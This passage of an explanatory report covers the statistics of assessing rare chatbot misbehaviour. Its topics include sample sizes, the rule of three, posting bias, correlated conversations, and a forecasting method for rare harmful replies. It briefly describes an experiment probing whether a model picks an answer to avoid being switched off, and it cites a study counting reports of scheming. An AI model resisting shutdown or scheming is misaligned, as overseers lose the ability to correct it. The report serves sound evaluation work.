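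These episodes don't show how often users' complaints reflect a real fault. They are public because a company or a researcher wrote them up, and a company has most reason to do so when it has found and fixed a fault. Complaints that fade without an explanation are seldom written up, and the Codex investigation is unusual in reporting that the team looked for a large fault and didn't find one. A provider could measure how often complaints reflect a fault by recording every surge in complaints before investigating it, then publishing how many surges were traced to one.

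## What a given number of conversations can establish

For most of August 2025, a fault in Anthropic's systems sent about one Claude Sonnet 4 request in 125 to the wrong servers. If the fault had affected requests at random, a person who sent ten would have had about an 8 per cent chance of encountering it, and a person who sent 100 about a 55 per cent chance. Users who complained and users who saw nothing wrong could both have been reporting accurately. For the same reason, a handful of conversations, and sometimes even thousands, can support only limited conclusions.

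### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a chatbot does something in a share *p* of conversations, and a tester holds *n* conversations with it. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing without the behaviour. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them pass without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who holds 50 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. She would need about 700 conversations for a 50 per cent chance and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

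| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10 conversations | In 50 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.5% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

A few conversations are enough to show that a behaviour is common. If a tester plans five conversations and all five show the behaviour, it probably occurs in more than half of conversations of that kind. If the rate were 55 per cent, all five would show it only about one time in 20.

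One odd conversation out of 50 suggests a rate of 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 per cent to about 11 per cent. The interval also assumes that the observer decided on 50 conversations beforehand. An observer who keeps going until the chatbot does something odd will always have an odd conversation to publish, however low the rate.

### When nothing happens

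A run of clean conversations doesn't show that the rate of misbehaviour is zero. Statisticians take the highest rate reasonably compatible with *n* clean conversations to be the rate *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut that medical researchers call the rule of three. After 100 clean conversations the limit is about 3 per cent, because a chatbot that misbehaves in three conversations out of 100 would still pass such a test about one time in 20. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean conversations.

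The shortcut works for samples of more than about 30. For ten clean conversations it gives a limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent. Researchers who want more confidence can use a more flexible formula, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for early medical trials. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

When researchers claim that a treatment had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical research, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to chatbots. A tester who checks replies only for insults will miss an invented reference, so her finding of no faults in 100 conversations applies only to insults. If each conversation lasted five messages, they reveal little about a fault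 like the one Roose met at his forty-fourth message. The 3 per cent limit also applies only to the kind of conversation she held, so 100 requests for recipes put no limit on how often the chatbot would respond badly to a suicidal teenager.

### One reply in a million

Replies far too rare for a tester to detect can still occur many times in a product as large as ChatGPT. By mid-2025 people were sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one message in a million gets a particular alarming reply, that makes more than 2,500 such replies a day. A person who sends ten messages a day would have less than half a per cent chance of getting one in a year. A newspaper could therefore print a genuine example every day even if the provider is right that such replies are very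 rare.

The number has grown since. In August 2025, OpenAI said daily messages across all versions of ChatGPT, including business versions, had passed 3 billion, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*.

Message volume can be roughly estimated from more recent user counts. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* gives 700 million weekly users alongside the 2.5 billion daily messages, or about 3.6 messages a day each. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian news item that cites Bloomberg, puts weekly users above 1.2 billion, up from more than 900 million in February 2026. At the same rate, they would send about 4.3 billion messages a day and get about 4,300 one-in-a-million replies. Newcomers may use ChatGPT less than early users did, which would make this estimate too high, but OpenAI's *How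 ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people were sending 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up.

### What users choose to post

Outsiders mostly learn of odd chatbot replies when users post them, and users are more willing to post an odd conversation than an ordinary one. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1 per cent of conversations are odd, and that users post 1 in 100 odd conversations and 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones. A million conversations then include 1,000 odd ones, of which users post 10, and 999,000 ordinary ones, of which they post about 100. Odd conversations make up about 9 per cent of those posted, roughly 90 times their share of all conversations.

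If *p* is the true share of odd conversations, *a* the chance that a user posts an odd one and *b* the chance that a user posts an ordinary one, then the odd share of posted conversations is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 100 in this example. If the chatbot behaved identically but users were only ten times as likely to post an odd conversation as an ordinary one, about 1 per cent of the posts would be odd. If they were 1,000 times as likely, about half would be.

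Anyone who knows the ratio can also use the formula to estimate the share of harmful conversations from the share of harmful posts. Zhang and colleagues classed 29.3 per cent of the Replika excerpts they collected from Reddit as harmful. The true share would be about 4 per cent if users were ten times as likely to post a harmful exchange as a harmless one, and about 0.4 per cent if they were 100 times as likely. We can't tell from the posts alone which ratio is closer.

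People who monitor the safety of medicines have the same problem with reports from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to work out how common a side effect is. The guidance instead recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in studies, although this can make a side effect that never appeared among them look more common than it is. A crude upper limit from 100 test conversations has the same advantage over a percentage of posts, because the tester knows how many conversations she held.

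An absence of posts about something can be informative if people would have posted had it happened. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey about burglary. If 99 per cent of a city's population respond and none reports a burglary, burglaries there must be rare. The same result from 10 per cent of the population is much weaker evidence.

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and one in 100 of those it threatened would post about it. If it threatened users in three conversations per million, there would be 300 threats and about three posts, and the chance of no posts would be about 5 per cent. Finding none would therefore suggest that threats are rarer than three per million conversations. But finding no posts about wrong drug doses would be very weak evidence that such errors are rare, because most people who get a wrong dose from a chatbot don't know it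 is wrong.

### Many conversations from few people

All these calculations treat each conversation as independent of the others. Conversations from one person tend to resemble each other, because that person has the same interests, the same way of asking and often the same account with the same memory. Statisticians measure this with a within-user correlation, written *ρ*. It is 0 if two conversations from the same user are no more alike than two from different users, and 1 if all of a user's conversations turn out the same way. If *n* is the total number of conversations and each user supplies *m* of them, they carry about as much information as

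*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones.

If 500 conversations come from ten users, *m* is 50. If *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 conversations are equivalent to about 46 independent ones. If none of them shows a certain behaviour, the upper limit on its rate is about 6.5 per cent (3/46), not 0.6 per cent (3/500).

Collecting more conversations from the same people adds little information. Five thousand conversations from these ten users would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and collecting more could not raise that figure above the number of users divided by *ρ*. One conversation from each of 500 users would be equivalent to 500 independent ones. The formula assumes that everyone supplies the same number of conversations. The loss is greater when a few people supply most of them, as in the log where 2 per cent of the fiction writers produced over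 80 per cent of the fiction.

Repeating prompts, like counting the same users repeatedly, adds fewer independent observations than the number of replies suggests. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, about 89 per cent of the replies to 36 of them were harmful, and none of the replies to the other 24 were. The correlation between replies to the same prompt is therefore about 0.76 or more, so the 1,200 replies are equivalent to fewer than 80 independent ones as evidence about prompts of this kind.

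### Why reports can rise faster than the rate

The number of incidents that researchers find in public posts is a product of four quantities:

reports = use × rate × chance of posting × chance of detection.

Use is the number of conversations, and the rate is the share of them in which the behaviour occurs. The chance of detection is the chance that the researchers identify an existing post through their search and scoring.

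Suppose that over five months use doubles, the rate of misbehaviour rises by a factor of 1.2, the chance of posting by 1.7 and the chance of detection by 1.2. Reports would then rise 4.9-fold, the same as in *Scheming in the wild*, although the chatbots would be only a fifth more likely to misbehave. These inputs are illustrative, and others fit equally well. If use rose by a factor of 1.3, the rate of misbehaviour by 2.9 and the chance of posting by 1.3, while detection stayed the same, reports would also rise 4.9-fold, but mostly because of worse behaviour.

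The amount people use a chatbot can change greatly within months. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports, using figures OpenAI gave Axios, that ChatGPT handled 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by the middle of 2025. Even if behaviour and posting habits had stayed the same, the number of reports would have grown two and a half times.

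Users can become much more likely to post about an incident after one story is widely shared, because they learn what to look for and that other people are interested. Detection can improve without any change to the software if people start using the search terms to describe incidents. Researchers can check for this by reading a random sample of posts that the search missed, once at the start and once at the end. They usually need the provider's figures to know how much the chatbot is used. If the provider agrees, it is simpler to draw random samples of conversations at two dates and measure the rate of incidents directly.

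### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Before a release, a provider may want to know whether a product will do something dangerous once in a million messages, but be able to test only a thousand. The rule of three is little help, because a thousand messages with no dangerous response show only that the rate is probably below three in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to learn more from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's own models.

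Testers often send a query once and record whether the reply was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They either calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence, or send the query many times and count the harmful replies. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses have a small elicitation probability above zero, which a single refusal would not reveal.

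Much of the risk in large-scale use comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it often follows a simple pattern,

log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *c* − *k* log *n*,

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. On a graph of the left side against log *n*, this is a straight line, and they extend it to larger values of *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

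To illustrate the extension, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50. Researchers could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful reply to predict that a larger set would include a query that produces one about every fiftieth time.

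The forecasts can then be combined into the chance of at least one harmful reply when users send *n* different queries once each:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. If all the probabilities are equal, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ again. Jones and colleagues found that this risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability, because many small chances add up.

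To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities rather than just the highest. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. These errors are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny.

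A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to avoid being switched off. For individual questions, the forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer was off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does in an open conversation.

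The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as the queries in real use. That may be roughly true if a provider draws them from last month's logs, but users find new purposes for a product, and people who want to misuse it adapt to its refusals. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. Ten values are not many for fitting a line, and a small test may not reach the region where the pattern holds.

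Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold. They suggest that reaching billions of queries requires "only slightly more extrapolation", which seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to the 2.5 billion messages sent in a day is a factor of 2.5 million. Their experiments also used single queries, so they don't show whether the method would forecast a fault that develops over forty messages.

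The method would be expensive for outsiders, because a chat interface doesn't display the model's probabilities and they would have to send each query many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sending each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times, for a total of at least a million replies.

They also compare forecasting with searching for inputs that make a model fail, which many posed tests do on a small scale. A search can find failures that are too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

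### What to record

Most of these calculations need numbers that a screenshot doesn't show. Someone who posts a single strange reply can take a few minutes to add the product details, the full transcript and the number of attempts. Anyone who publishes a percentage should meet the whole standard.

| Detail of the product | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Product and plan | Free and paid versions may use different models, tools and limits. |
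| Model label on the screen | It narrows down which model replied, although the provider may pass some messages to another one. |
| Date | Providers change products without notice, and a date lets others match the transcript to a known change. |
| Region | Features, safeguards and legal restrictions can differ between countries. |
| Memory and custom instructions | Either can prompt a reply that seems to come from nowhere in the transcript. |

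The transcript should be complete, because each reply depends on everything before it and readers need to see who raised a subject. If privacy requires cuts, the tester should mark each one and describe what was removed.

Testers should report every attempt, including the uneventful ones, because readers otherwise can't tell how many there were. If a chatbot gives a particular reply 5 per cent of the time, a person who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting it at least once. A reader who sees only the attempt that produced it will probably assume the chatbot usually answers this way.

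Repeating the conversation in new accounts, preferably with a different person typing, shows whether the behaviour depends on one user's history. It also reduces the clustering that makes 500 conversations only as informative as 46 independent ones. Failure to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because a new account lacks the memories that may have caused it. Chance also matters, since a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in ten will be absent from all five repeats 59 per cent of the time.

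A neutral control question, asked in a new conversation, helps readers judge whether a leading question produced the answer.

Coders shouldn't know which system they are scoring, because they may expect a newer model to do better or a disliked company's product to do worse. Somebody else can first remove product names and put the replies into one format. A coder who uses chatbots every day may still recognise one by its style, so it is worth asking the coders afterwards to guess which system they scored.

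At least two coders should score the same replies independently, and the researchers should publish the inter-rater agreement from before the coders discussed their scores. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the chatbots or the coders. For rare behaviour, the researchers should report kappa as well as the percentage of replies on which the coders agree, because that percentage will be high whenever both coders flag very few replies. It also helps to report how many of the replies flagged by either coder were flagged by both.
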